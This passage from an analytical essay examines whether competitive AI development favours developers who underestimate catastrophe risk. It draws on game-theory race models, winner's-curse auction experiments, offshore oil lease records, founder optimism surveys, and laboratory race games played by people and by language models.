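Worried players match their rivals in these two models because a follower's work costs nothing and adds no danger. Polborn also considers a variant in which x is a costly investment. Players who value winning considerably less than the others may then invest less and fall behind. A pessimist values winning less because it sees a higher chance that no one will be around to enjoy the prize, but the difference is small unless the disagreement about risk is large. A developer that puts the risk at 10% values the prize at 90% of its full worth, and one that puts it at 3% values it at 97%. A developer would have to put the risk at around 50% to value the prize at roughly half what an optimist does.

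Pessimism has a stronger effect if every developer's work adds to the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe can start at any lab and would destroy what every lab has at stake. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Each lab weighs this against the extra hazard from its own research, which it can reduce by slowing down even if its rivals don't.

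In Gan's model, the labs agree about the hazard. If one lab believed the hazard was a third of its real size, it would also think a month's delay reduced the hazard by only a third as much as it really does. That lab would put more computing power into research, arrive earlier and be more likely to win. A pessimistic lab would do the opposite. The optimistic lab's head start may be short, though, because the supply of computing power keeps growing. In Gan's calibration, a lab that halves its research share from 50% to 25% of its computing power arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18.

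The calibration also shows how much labs can race even when they don't disagree. Three labs finish in 18 months the work that would take them 69 months under a common rule on research shares. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that pace.

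A cautious developer may also wait to learn from its rival's deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system at once or spend a period testing it. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe and, because the two systems are similar, gives the rival information about its own. Going first wins a larger share of the market, which can cause a race to the bottom in which both firms deploy too early. But if tests are unreliable, each firm would like the other to go first and take the risk. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome changes from a race to the bottom to too little early deployment, and finally to no early deployment.

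Both firms again share one view of the risk. If their views differed and only one firm went first, it would naturally be the optimist, and the pessimist would be glad to let it. However, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm. That assumption fails for an irreversible catastrophe, which would leave the other firm no chance to learn from it.

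These models suggest that whether a low risk estimate puts a developer ahead depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes only from the most advanced system, a worried developer has little reason to stay behind, so optimism gives nobody a lasting lead. But worried developers do have a reason to slow down if their own research is dangerous, for example because any lab could lose control of a system during training. Less worried developers then take the lead.

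### When the cost of a catastrophe cancels out

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, developers deploy too early even when they judge the risk correctly. The payoffs show what this means for mistaken estimates. Two players choose when to deploy. Write V for the value of the technology, I for the cost of deploying it, q for the probability that it is safe, D for each player's loss in a catastrophe, and S for the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. Their payoffs are:

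- leader: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I
- follower: SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both. It cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and the player prefers to lead as soon as V exceeds

I / [(1 − 2S)q].

The probability of a catastrophe affects this threshold through q, but its size does not, so risk estimates still matter, though much less than they would for a developer with no rival. Suppose that deploying costs 1, a catastrophe causes a loss of 19, and the second player gets nothing. A developer that correctly puts the risk at 10% wants to lead once V is above 1.11. If it believes the risk is 3.4%, the threshold is 1.04. Without a rival, it would deploy only when the expected result was positive, which requires V to be above 3.2 at the true risk and above 1.7 at the mistaken one. Competition removes most of the caution that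 a correct estimate would otherwise produce, so correcting the estimate makes the developer only slightly more cautious.

The cost of catastrophe cancels because the follower's payoff assumes that the rival deploys at that moment, with the same chance of catastrophe. If waiting could persuade the rival to wait too, catastrophe would no longer be equally likely either way, and its cost would affect the player's choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can observe each other and stop together, so the level of risk determines whether they race or pace.

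The cost also comes back if each player thinks that its own system is safer than its rival's. Let q_self be the probability that a player's own system is safe, and q_rival the probability that it assigns to its rival's. With S at zero, the advantage of leading is then

q_self × V − I + D(q_self − q_rival).

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the last term the "saviour premium", the benefit of keeping the less safe system off the market. In the example above, suppose a developer believes its own system has a risk of 3.4% and its rival's a risk of 10%. The premium is 19 × 0.066, or about 1.25, which is more than the total loss it expects from deploying. The developer would want to go first even if the technology were worth nothing. A larger D increases this incentive, so the developers most afraid of a catastrophe can have the strongest reason to hurry.

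In this model, a player deploys only slightly earlier if it is too optimistic about the technology in general, but much earlier if it overrates its own safety measures relative to its rival's. The leader will tend to be the developer that most overrates its own safety advantage, and that developer may still be very worried about AI.

### The number of developers

As shown earlier, the most optimistic of many estimates lies further below the truth than the most optimistic of a few. Polborn, however, finds that more players make the race safer. If the prize is no larger than the loss from a catastrophe, recklessness is greatest with two players and declines as others join. With many rivals, slightly loosening limits is less likely to turn a loss into a win, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each player because, in Polborn's words, "dead is dead". In his condition with v = 0.1, the survival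 elasticity that is enough to restrain the most reckless player falls from 0.024a with two players to 0.016a with five.

The two effects work in opposite directions. Suppose players misjudge the survival elasticity by random factors with a standard deviation of 1 on a logarithmic scale. On average, the lowest estimate is then too low by 0.56 log units with two players and 1.16 with five. The true elasticity must be higher by the same amounts to restrain the most optimistic player, which means at least 0.042a with two players and 0.050a with five. With these errors included, more players make the race slightly more dangerous.

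In Polborn's worked case, the survival elasticity equals the odds of a catastrophe, so we can turn these numbers into probabilities. The table gives the true catastrophe risk in the safest equilibrium for other group sizes and error sizes, with v = 0.1 and a = 3.

| Players | No errors (Polborn's case) | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 8.7% | 11% | 18% |
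| 3 | 6.1% | 9.0% | 13% | 26% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 7.8% | 13% | 33% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 5.5% | 11% | 37% |

Polborn's conclusion nearly holds when errors are small, since each player after the third reduces the risk, but large errors reverse the conclusion. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the two effects almost cancel out, and the number of players hardly matters. In every row of the table, the size of the errors matters more than the number of players.

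Polborn's result also assumes that restraint has no downside except a weaker product. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach the opposite conclusion with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed, so the chance that the first AGI causes a catastrophe rises with the number of firms. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

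In other models, too, more developers usually bring more danger. Armstrong and colleagues find this both when teams know no one's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Gan finds that labs race harder as their number grows, provided the total hazard at a given research share stays the same. If each additional lab adds to that hazard, the labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

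These results come from what developers gain by going faster, not from differences in their risk estimates. Misjudging the risk would add to the danger the results describe.

### What a lead reveals about rivals' estimates

So far, we have assumed that optimistic developers take their risk estimates at face value. A careful developer would ask why it is in the lead. If its rivals have studied the same technology and held back, they may know something it doesn't.

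In an economic model by Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), two players compete to be first to invest in a risky project. The project is worth the same to both, and each receives private information about it. A player that moves first learns that its rival has not yet moved, perhaps because the rival has seen a negative result. A rational player allows for this and demands stronger evidence before investing, so the fear of a winner's curse slows the race. Choi and colleagues explain that disclosing negative results can either lessen or worsen the problem of premature investment in this model. They also point out that the model includes no safety risk or harm to society.

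Moscarini and Squintani (2010) analyse a research race in which two firms don't know how promising an invention is. Each has private information about its promise and can see only whether its rival is still working on it. When one firm quits, the survivor learns that its rival's information was discouraging. It may regret having stayed so long, which the paper calls the survivor's curse, and may well quit too. If AI developers reasoned like this, a rival's withdrawal would raise the leader's risk estimate. The inference would be weaker than in the model, since an AI company may also withdraw because it has run out of money.

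Rational players in such models still act on their private information, so the leader is usually the one who received the most favorable signal. But they correct for this selection, and their final estimates are right on average. In a race with noisy estimates, the leader will therefore tend to underestimate the risk only if developers fail to make this correction, either because they don't think of it or because they don't regard their rivals' caution as evidence.

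Van den Steen (2004) describes people who start from different beliefs and don't treat others' opinions as information. Each person picks the action they rate most highly, and so tends to pick one they overrate. This works like the optimizer's curse, and it also makes people think their own choice is better than other people's.

The effect could give every developer a saviour premium at once. Suppose there are three safety plans, each with a true risk of 10%, and developers estimate each plan's risk with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. Each developer adopts the plan that looks safest to it. On average, it will put that plan's risk at about 4.5% and the risk of each of the other two at about 14.5%. If three developers adopt different plans, each will think its rivals' plans are roughly three times as risky as its own, and this mistaken belief will give each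 a reason to try to finish first.

### How much of the error reaches the leader

Let r be the correlation between developers' optimism and whatever decides the lead, such as a combination of spending, talent and luck. At r = 1, the most optimistic developer always leads, and at r = 0, optimism makes no difference. Real races probably lie somewhere in between.

As before, s is the standard deviation of the estimation errors, and m is the average of the largest of N errors, in standard deviations. The developer that leads is on average m standard deviations above the others' mean in whatever decides the race. If this quantity and the errors follow bell curves, only a fraction r of that advantage carries over to optimism. The leader's underestimate is therefore

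r × m × s.

For five developers, errors of 1 in log-odds and a true risk of 10%, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation r | Leader's average underestimate, in log-odds | Leader's risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 7.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 9.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 10% |
| −0.3 | −0.35 | 13.6% |

At r = 0.3, the leader still underestimates the risk, but by a little over a quarter instead of two-thirds. With only two developers, the more optimistic one would lead about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if optimism made no difference.

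Armstrong and colleagues' scoring rule can show how a correlation of this size might arise. With μ = 1, the teams' capabilities have a standard deviation of 0.29. If differences in optimism make their safety levels vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, capability varies about three times as much as safety does, and r is roughly 0.33. With μ = 2, r would be about 0.17. It would reach 0.7 only if optimism affected the teams' scores as much as capability does.

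The race can be dangerous even when r is low. In the extended version of Polborn's model, every developer matches the pace that the most optimistic one would choose, so r is zero and the leader's own estimate is right on average. In the five-developer example, the most optimistic developer believes the risk is 3.4%. The formula measures the error in the leader's judgment, which is a measure of the danger only if the leader acts on that judgment rather than trying to keep up with another developer.

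The correlation could also be negative. Developers that fear a catastrophe may work harder to stay in front, as Karnofsky advises. Talented researchers may also prefer to work for careful companies, which is one of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting that recklessness wins. In either case, the leader would tend to overestimate the risk. At r = −0.3, the leader would estimate a true risk of 10% as 13.6% on average.

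## Experiments: whether people correct for selection

A leading developer that fully corrected for selection would, on average, no longer underestimate catastrophe risk. Thaler points out that whether bidders at auctions make this correction is an empirical question. Economists have studied it in the laboratory, where the experimenter knows what an item is worth and can measure each bidder's error.

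### Jars of coins

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, auctioned coins and paper clips to 419 business students in twelve classes at Boston University. Each class took part in four auctions, one for 800 pennies, one for 160 nickels and two for lots of paper clips to which the experimenters had given a cash value. Every item was worth $8, but the students didn't know this. The highest bidder paid the bid and received the value in cash. The students also wrote down their best estimate of each item's value and a range that they were 90% sure contained it. The closest estimate won a $2 prize.

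Their estimates averaged only $5.13, so the students as a group were pessimistic. The winning bid still averaged $10.01, and the average winner lost $2.01. Someone who had seen only the class's average estimate would have expected the winners to make a profit.

The students did bid a little below their estimates. Bazerman and Samuelson's regression implies that a student with the average estimate bid about $3.70. But how far a bidder should go below their estimate depends on how uncertain the value is and how many others are bidding, and the students took little account of either. A student whose 90% range was a dollar wider bid only three cents less. The experimenters told everyone how many bidders were in the auction, from 4 to 26, but the number had no significant effect on bids. General caution is therefore different from correcting for selection, and a developer can add a safety margin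 to its risk estimate while still ignoring what its place in the race implies about that estimate.

Because the students didn't adjust, the winners' losses grew with both uncertainty and competition. A 20% increase in uncertainty about the item raised the average winning bid by 43%, while a 20% increase in the number of bidders raised it by 5%. As in the earlier calculations, the size of the errors mattered more than the number of bidders. The exact percentages are unreliable because a few extremely high bids influenced them.

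### Practice, losses and bankruptcy

The students had no practice, and they learned no results until all four auctions were over. Perhaps people learn to shade their bids once they start losing money. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) describes experiments that gave bidders this chance. The experimenters drew a random value for each auction and gave each bidder a private signal within a known distance of it. After each auction, everybody saw the true value and all the bids and signals. Bidders started with some cash, and those who lost it all had to stop.

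Bidders could have avoided all losses by assuming that the item was worth the lowest value consistent with their signal, which the experimenters calculated for them. Yet after two or three practice rounds, beginners lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine auctions, when the best strategy would have earned $1.90. Only 17% of the auctions made a profit for the winner, and 40% of the beginners went bankrupt. 59% of all bids were above the level at which a winner would break even on average, so a few reckless bidders can't explain this result.

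Experience helped bidders, but only in small groups. In Kagel and Levin (1986), *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, all the bidders had taken part in at least one earlier experiment. With three or four bidders, they made an average profit of $4.32 per auction, compared with $7.48 for the best strategy. With six or seven, they lost an average of $0.54, when the best strategy would have earned $4.82. Bidders should bid further below their estimates when they have more rivals, but these bid more aggressively. They had apparently learned how much to bid in a small group without learning why, so they didn't adjust correctly to a larger one. If AI developers react to new competitors in the same way, they will speed up just when being in the lead has become a stronger sign of optimism about risk.

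Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989), in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*, tested construction executives with an average of more than 20 years in the industry. The executives competed to supply an item of unknown cost, and the lowest offer won. This is closer to the AI case than an ordinary auction is, because the winner tends to be whoever most underestimates something bad. With four bidders, the executives lost an average of $1.01 per auction, while the best strategy would have earned them $5.42. Economics students lost $0.37 in the same task. In both groups, about two-thirds of the winning offers were too low to break even on average.

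When the number of bidders rose to seven, the executives raised their offers slightly. They were right to raise them, but the increase was too small and their losses grew. Only five executives took part, and their average loss with four bidders was not clearly different from zero. The more reliable finding is that they missed nearly all the profit that careful bidders would have made.

These executives ran successful businesses, so they presumably didn't make the same mistake at work. Dyer and colleagues think the executives had learned rules of thumb that required detailed knowledge of their own market and so didn't help in the laboratory. (After hearing the instructions, one executive asked, "What is my overhead at this time?") Dyer and colleagues therefore expect the winner's curse to be strongest when a market is new or its participants change often.

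In the laboratory, the most optimistic bidders went bankrupt first and had to leave, so the remaining group became more careful even if no individual learned anything. Nothing comparable removes the most optimistic developers from an AI race. Until a catastrophe happens, a developer's optimism about the risk does it no harm and can bring it customers and investment.

Information from other bidders made the executives more careful. In some of the auctions with seven bidders, Dyer and colleagues announced the highest cost estimate any bidder had received. Theory predicts that rational bidders, who have already corrected for selection, would lower their offers in response by $1.60 on average. The executives raised theirs by $2.91. This result comes from only 11 auctions, but it suggests that hearing the most pessimistic estimate can lead people to partly correct for selection when they fail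 to do so on their own.

*Efficiency in Auctions with Private and Common Values* reports experiments in which part of an item's value was the same for everyone and part differed between bidders. Some participants fell for the winner's curse, but the auctions were still nearly as efficient as theory predicted, meaning the item usually went to a bidder who valued it highly. By analogy, the leader in an AI race could be highly capable and still underestimate the risk.

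### Ignoring what others' actions reveal

One explanation for these results is that people misunderstand their rivals. Eyster and Rabin (2005) formalized this idea in a model called cursed equilibrium. Charness and Levin (2007) explain in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* that a cursed player correctly predicts how often others take each action but underestimates how much those actions depend on what the others know. The model measures this neglect on a scale from 0, for a fully rational player, to 1, for a player who ignores the connection.

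Charness and Levin illustrate the winner's curse with a takeover. A company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and 50% more to a buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and will accept any bid at least that high. If the buyer bids 60, the owner accepts only if the company is worth 60 or less to him. The companies sold at that price are therefore worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who loses 15 on average, or a quarter of the bid. The average loss is the same fraction of any successful bid up to 100, so the best bid is zero.

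A fully cursed buyer knows that 60% of owners would accept a bid of 60, but doesn't realize that these are the owners of the less valuable companies. Such a buyer expects to get an average company, worth 75 after the takeover, whatever the bid. For a bid of b, the expected profit then seems to be

(b/100) × (75 − b),

which is highest at b = 37.5. In earlier experiments with this game, people usually bid even more, between 50 and 75.

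A cursed AI developer might know that most of its rivals have decided not to build a system, but not treat their decisions as evidence about the risk. In the earlier example with a true risk of 10%, the lowest of five estimates was about 3.4%. A rational developer that knew it had the lowest estimate would correct it to roughly 10%, while a fully cursed one would stay at 3.4%. A developer halfway between them would estimate about 6.7%. If building is worthwhile only at a risk below 5%, even this partial correction would stop the developer from building.

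### The same mistake without any rivals

Charness and Levin then tested whether people would still make the mistake when there was no other person whose behavior they could misunderstand. On a computer screen, they showed students at the University of California, Santa Barbara 100 cards with values from 0 to 99, then shuffled the cards and turned them face down. Each student made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, the student paid the bid and received one and a half times the value. This is the takeover problem without an owner, so the best bid is still zero.

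Average bids ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the order of the tasks and the instructions. The share of zero bids ranged from 8% to 40% and was highest among students who had received more detailed instructions and had already played an easier version. Thirty rounds with immediate results made little difference. Boredom with bidding zero doesn't explain the high bids, because more than 80% of bids were still too high in another version, where the cards ran from 20 to 119 and a bid of 40 made a small profit on average.

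In the easier version, every card was worth either 0 or 99. The only sensible choices were to bid zero, or to bid 99 and accept an even chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. Between 30% and 59% of bids were zero. Cursed equilibrium predicts a bid of zero here, even if we treat the computer as another player, so it can't explain the many bids of 99.

To test whether a taste for gambling explains the overbids, Charness and Levin offered the same choices to 86 other people as plain lotteries. With the possible gains and losses written out, 80% chose the option that corresponds to the best bid. Charness and Levin conclude that most people who overbid do so because they have trouble working out beforehand what they could infer from an event if it happened, not because they want the gamble.

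A developer would need to reason this way to correct its risk estimate before the race is decided. The lottery result gives some reason to think that spelling out the answer would help, although a lottery with known odds is much easier to understand than the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The 388 people in the card experiments each started with $15 of the experimenters' money. A company with billions at stake would presumably think harder and hire analysts. Charness and Levin also mention evidence that the mistake isn't universal. The most experienced bidders in Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiments avoided it, and Harrison and List (2005) found that experienced people mostly avoid it in familiar roles but often make it in unfamiliar ones. But learning is easier in the laboratory than in AI development, because participants get dozens of attempts and see the result of each within seconds.

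### A laboratory AI race

The auction experiments test whether people correct for selection, but they don't involve a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, put online participants in pairs and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2.

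A player who won the race could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of the player's choices that were unsafe. Players saw their current risk on the screen throughout.

Participants chose unsafe development about 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but there was no difference. Their other main prediction was that people's attitudes to risk would influence how often they chose unsafe development. To measure these attitudes, the researchers asked participants to choose one of six gambles before the race, but the choices did not predict how participants played.

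Even at the highest risk level, a participant who knew the risk exactly could have good reason to make an unsafe choice. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays safe. A single unsafe choice is then enough to win by half a step, and it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who makes it can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 from playing safe throughout and sharing the prize.

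After the two predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had chosen it in the round before, with odds 80–90% higher in the fullest statistical models. The link was weaker in the model planned in advance, where it narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

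The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe development, has less support. Players who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development when both players in their pair had just played safe. The effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.11). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

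If these patterns are real, they support the race models in which a worried developer speeds up to match a less worried one.

The race favored players who took more risks. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that winners chose unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers. But this isn't evidence that races select for mistaken estimates, because every player was told the risk. The setback also affected only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit the rival too.

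A similar game could test the selection argument directly. Each player would receive a different noisy estimate of the maximum risk, and a setback would wipe out both players' earnings. The experimenters could then compare the winners' estimates with the true figure and measure how strongly optimism correlates with taking the lead, which is r in the earlier formula for the leader's underestimate.

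### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including both researchers behind the human experiment, published a study in which AI language models played a version of the race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 chose unsafely 33% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%.

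Each model tended to play in fewer ways than the human participants did. When Pham and colleagues grouped similar records of play, about 87% fell into eleven common patterns, and every pattern occurred among the humans. GPT-5-nano followed one of three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its games. A model's average being close to the human average is therefore weak evidence that the model plays like a person.

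The models may not even have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97% of the time, but could work out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculate an expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not take this test and may be better at it. When the small model received a table showing the consequences of each move, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the margins of error overlap. If the increase is real, better information can encourage risk-taking when the rules reward it.

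The experiment provides little evidence about how companies would behave, but it shows how much behavior can vary even when the risk is the same for everyone and stated in the rules. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that GPT-5-nano thought the race was dangerous and that the Gemini models didn't.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. The effect of falling behind depended on how they described the company's executive to the model. With no description, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When they described the executive as very tolerant of risk, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last.

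## Field records: auctions, lending, insurance and forecasting

In laboratory auctions, bidders who overestimated an item's value lost money within minutes, and many went bankrupt. Optimism in business also leads to losses and bankruptcy, but these take longer, and the people who made the mistake often don't bear them.

### Offshore oil leases

Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote their 1971 article partly to explain why oil companies had earned poor returns in the Gulf of Mexico, which they reported were lower since 1950 than a local credit union would have paid. As Kagel (2003) summarizes their claim in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, companies ignored what winning implied about their estimates. A government study, *Bidding and production relationships for federal OCS leases* (1973), seemed to support this. Among leases sold from 1954 to 1962, those that drew the most and highest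 bids tended to produce more revenue, but less per dollar the winner had paid.

Capen told AAPG Explorer that when Atlantic, the three engineers' company, first tried to fix its overbidding, everyone corrected for it at once. The geologists lowered their estimated chances of success, the geophysicists shrank their targets, and Campbell took off another 30% or so. The company's bids were then so low that it bought nothing. The engineers then simulated the bidding 20,000 times, and from 1967 the company typically bid about 30% of its value estimate. Capen recalled one sale in which this saved about $300 million. He thought other companies learned slowly because results took five to ten years to arrive, and by then the managers responsible had moved or been promoted.

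Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, tested this claim on 1,200 leases sold off Louisiana and Texas from 1954 to 1969. They estimated each tract's profit from drilling and production records, subtracting royalties and the winning bid and discounting future sums at 5% a year. They also calculated what each company would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on at the price it bid, and what fraction of its actual bid it should have offered on each tract, using the same fraction throughout, to earn the most given its rivals' bids. The table shows the four biggest winners, Texaco, and the total for all bidders, with profits in millions of 1972 dollars.

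| Bidder | Leases won | Average profit if it had won every tract it bid on | Average profit on leases it won | Most profitable bid, as a fraction of its actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 164 | 5.09 | 3.25 | 0.85 |
| Continental, Cities Service, Arco and Getty (consortium) | 132 | 3.62 | 2.18 | 0.45 |
| Standard Oil of California | 125 | 5.76 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| Standard Oil of New Jersey | 94 | 2.78 | 3.63 | 0.90 |
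| Texaco | 44 | −1.18 | −8.50 | 0.15 |
| All bidders | 1,200 | 3.76 | 1.63 | – |

Selection cost the bidders more than half the profit they would have made on an average bid, but they still made a profit, at least before seismic survey costs and overheads. Most would have earned more by bidding less. Standard Oil of California would have made $358 million instead of $196 million if it had cut all its bids by 70%. The best cut for each bidder was calculated with hindsight, and for a few bidders it depends heavily on one or two tracts.

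Texaco's problem was worse than selection. It consistently overestimated what tracts were worth, so it would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on. Despite Texaco's optimism, Shell won nearly four times as many leases and made a good profit on them. Optimism helps a company win each auction, but its total number of leases also depends on how many tracts it explores and bids for. So r, the correlation between optimism and the lead in the earlier formula, can be low across an industry even if it is high in each auction. AI developers also compete through a long series of decisions, so the same could be true of them, though a single disastrous decision would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

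Nor did the losses remove Texaco, which had plenty of other income and remained one of the largest oil companies.

The evidence most favorable to Capen and his colleagues comes from tracts in unexplored areas that drew seven or more bids, where winners lost money on average. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau thought some companies might have neglected the winner's curse, but preferred another explanation. The bids were sealed, so nobody knew how many rivals would bid on a given tract. A company that correctly allowed for the usual number would bid too much when unusually many rivals bid, and too little when few did.

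They rejected inexperience as an explanation, because crowded tracts trailed the others by even more in the later sales. In a footnote they suggest that companies may have bid cautiously at first, seen high returns, and then become too aggressive in the late 1960s. If so, the companies learned the wrong lesson from experience. A run of AI releases without a disaster could likewise make developers too aggressive.

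### Whether the oil companies shaded

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, replaced the number of actual bids on each tract with the number of large companies that had bid on it or nearby. This was closer to what companies knew beforehand. Oil scouts watched which rivals were surveying an area, so a company could judge who was interested but couldn't see who would bid on which tract. The researchers studied leases sold from 1954 to 1970 in unexplored areas, and counted production through 1991.

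They measured the winner's curse by comparing all tracts that received a bid of a given size with the tracts that a bid of that size won. With six or fewer potential bidders, the tracts won for $1 million were worth about $2 million less, on average, than all the tracts that received a $1 million bid. With seven or more, the gap was about $5 million. (These figures are in 1982 dollars.) A company that ignored this gap would have done much worse where there was more competition. But average profits were essentially the same at both levels of competition, and the average lease sold for $6.2 million and earned a profit of $4.3 million after that price.

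Most of the large companies had therefore shaded their bids. Hendricks and colleagues reject a model in which companies ignore what winning reveals about a tract's value, but they also find that companies with few potential rivals tended to overestimate the value of the tracts that drew their highest bids. Texaco again did not shade its bids at all.

The two readings differ partly because "winner's curse" has two meanings. Kagel notes that many economists use it for the gap between a winner's naive estimate and the true value, even if the winner allows for that gap when bidding. Capen, Clapp and Campbell used it for the losses of winners who don't allow for the gap. So the gap in the oil records can be large even though most big companies avoided such losses.

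The evidence also differed, because many leases still had years of production ahead of them in 1971, while Hendricks and colleagues could count another two decades of output. They valued that output at sale-date prices, but the much higher prices after 1973 may have led companies to extract more than they had expected when they bid, which would make the bids look better than they were. Capen's company, Atlantic, also stood to gain from the claim, because the industry would pay the government less if every company lowered its bids. Atlantic's head of research called publication "legalized collusion".

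The 2003 study is the better evidence on the narrower question of whether large companies shaded their bids, because it uses outcomes for each tract and a sounder measure of competition. Its sample also ends before the 1971 article appeared, so the companies can't have learned to shade their bids from that article.

Oil companies had many results to learn from, since a large company bought dozens of leases. Of the 1,200 leases in the 1987 study, companies drilled 872, and only 472 produced oil or gas. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes.

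Leases next to a known deposit come closer to a situation AI developers could face. Companies that had drilled next door knew much more about these tracts than outsiders did. Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, found that outsiders made losses on average where no neighbor bid, and profits where they outbid a neighbor. Overall they roughly broke even, which suggests they bid cautiously enough to allow for what the neighbors knew. Their profits on good leases offset their losses on bad ones, but a developer that goes ahead where a better-informed rival has held back can't offset a catastrophe in this way.

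*Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* presents a theory in which fear of overpaying can also stop companies from bidding at all, even for leases worth having, and finds the bidding records consistent with it. In that theory, companies with favorable information may be better off if nobody colludes, so optimistic companies have the least reason to join a group that bids together.

### Founders and their lenders

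Starting a business sorts people by optimism, much as an auction does. In *The Borrower's Curse*, De Meza and Southey (1996) model people who choose between a job and a business of their own. In their model, banks judge the chances of success correctly, but some would-be founders are too optimistic. These optimists start businesses while the realists keep their jobs, so banks lend mainly to optimists.

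In an invented example, a business costs $100,000 to start, pays $180,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and has a 60% chance of success. Its expected profit is $8,000, so someone who would give up $20,000 in earnings by leaving a job should stay. Someone who believes the chance of success is 80% expects a profit of $44,000 and starts the business. If a bank lends half the money, it must ask for about $83,000 back to break even, because it will be repaid only 60% of the time. The founder thinks this is too much and uses as much of their own savings as possible, but still goes ahead if they have to borrow.

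In this example, the bank knows the true odds and has no reason to refuse the loan, because it charges for the risk and the founder bears the cost of the mistake. Well-informed lenders therefore don't necessarily stop an optimist. An investor could likewise make a sound investment in an AI developer whose risk estimate is far too low, particularly if most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

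Surveys support the premise that founders are very optimistic. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) surveyed nearly 3,000 new American business owners. About 81% put their chance of success at 70% or higher, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Roughly half of new American businesses close within five years, though some of these were doing well when their owners closed or sold them. Landier and Thesmar (2009) compared French founders' initial expectations with their later situation. At the start, 56% expected their business to grow and 6% expected difficulties. Three years later, the figures were 38% and 17%.

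Running a business might itself make people optimistic, so these surveys can't prove that optimists are more likely to start one. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2014) found both effects in British data that followed the same people for years. Employees who later became self-employed had already overestimated their future finances by more than employees who never made the switch, and their optimism rose further once they worked for themselves.

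Optimism seems to help people enter business more than it helps them succeed in it. In a later study of the same British survey, de Meza and colleagues (2019) found that business owners with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism. Their optimism was measured while they were still employees, so disappointing business results can't have affected it. If AI development worked the same way, optimists would be common among the companies that enter the race but less common among the leaders. But these business owners misjudged their own income, which eventually shows up in their accounts, whereas an AI developer could misjudge catastrophe risk without its accounts ever showing it.

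The surveys also don't cover danger to others. Someone may overestimate a company's profits but judge its product's danger accurately, or even overestimate it.

### Insurers that underestimate claims

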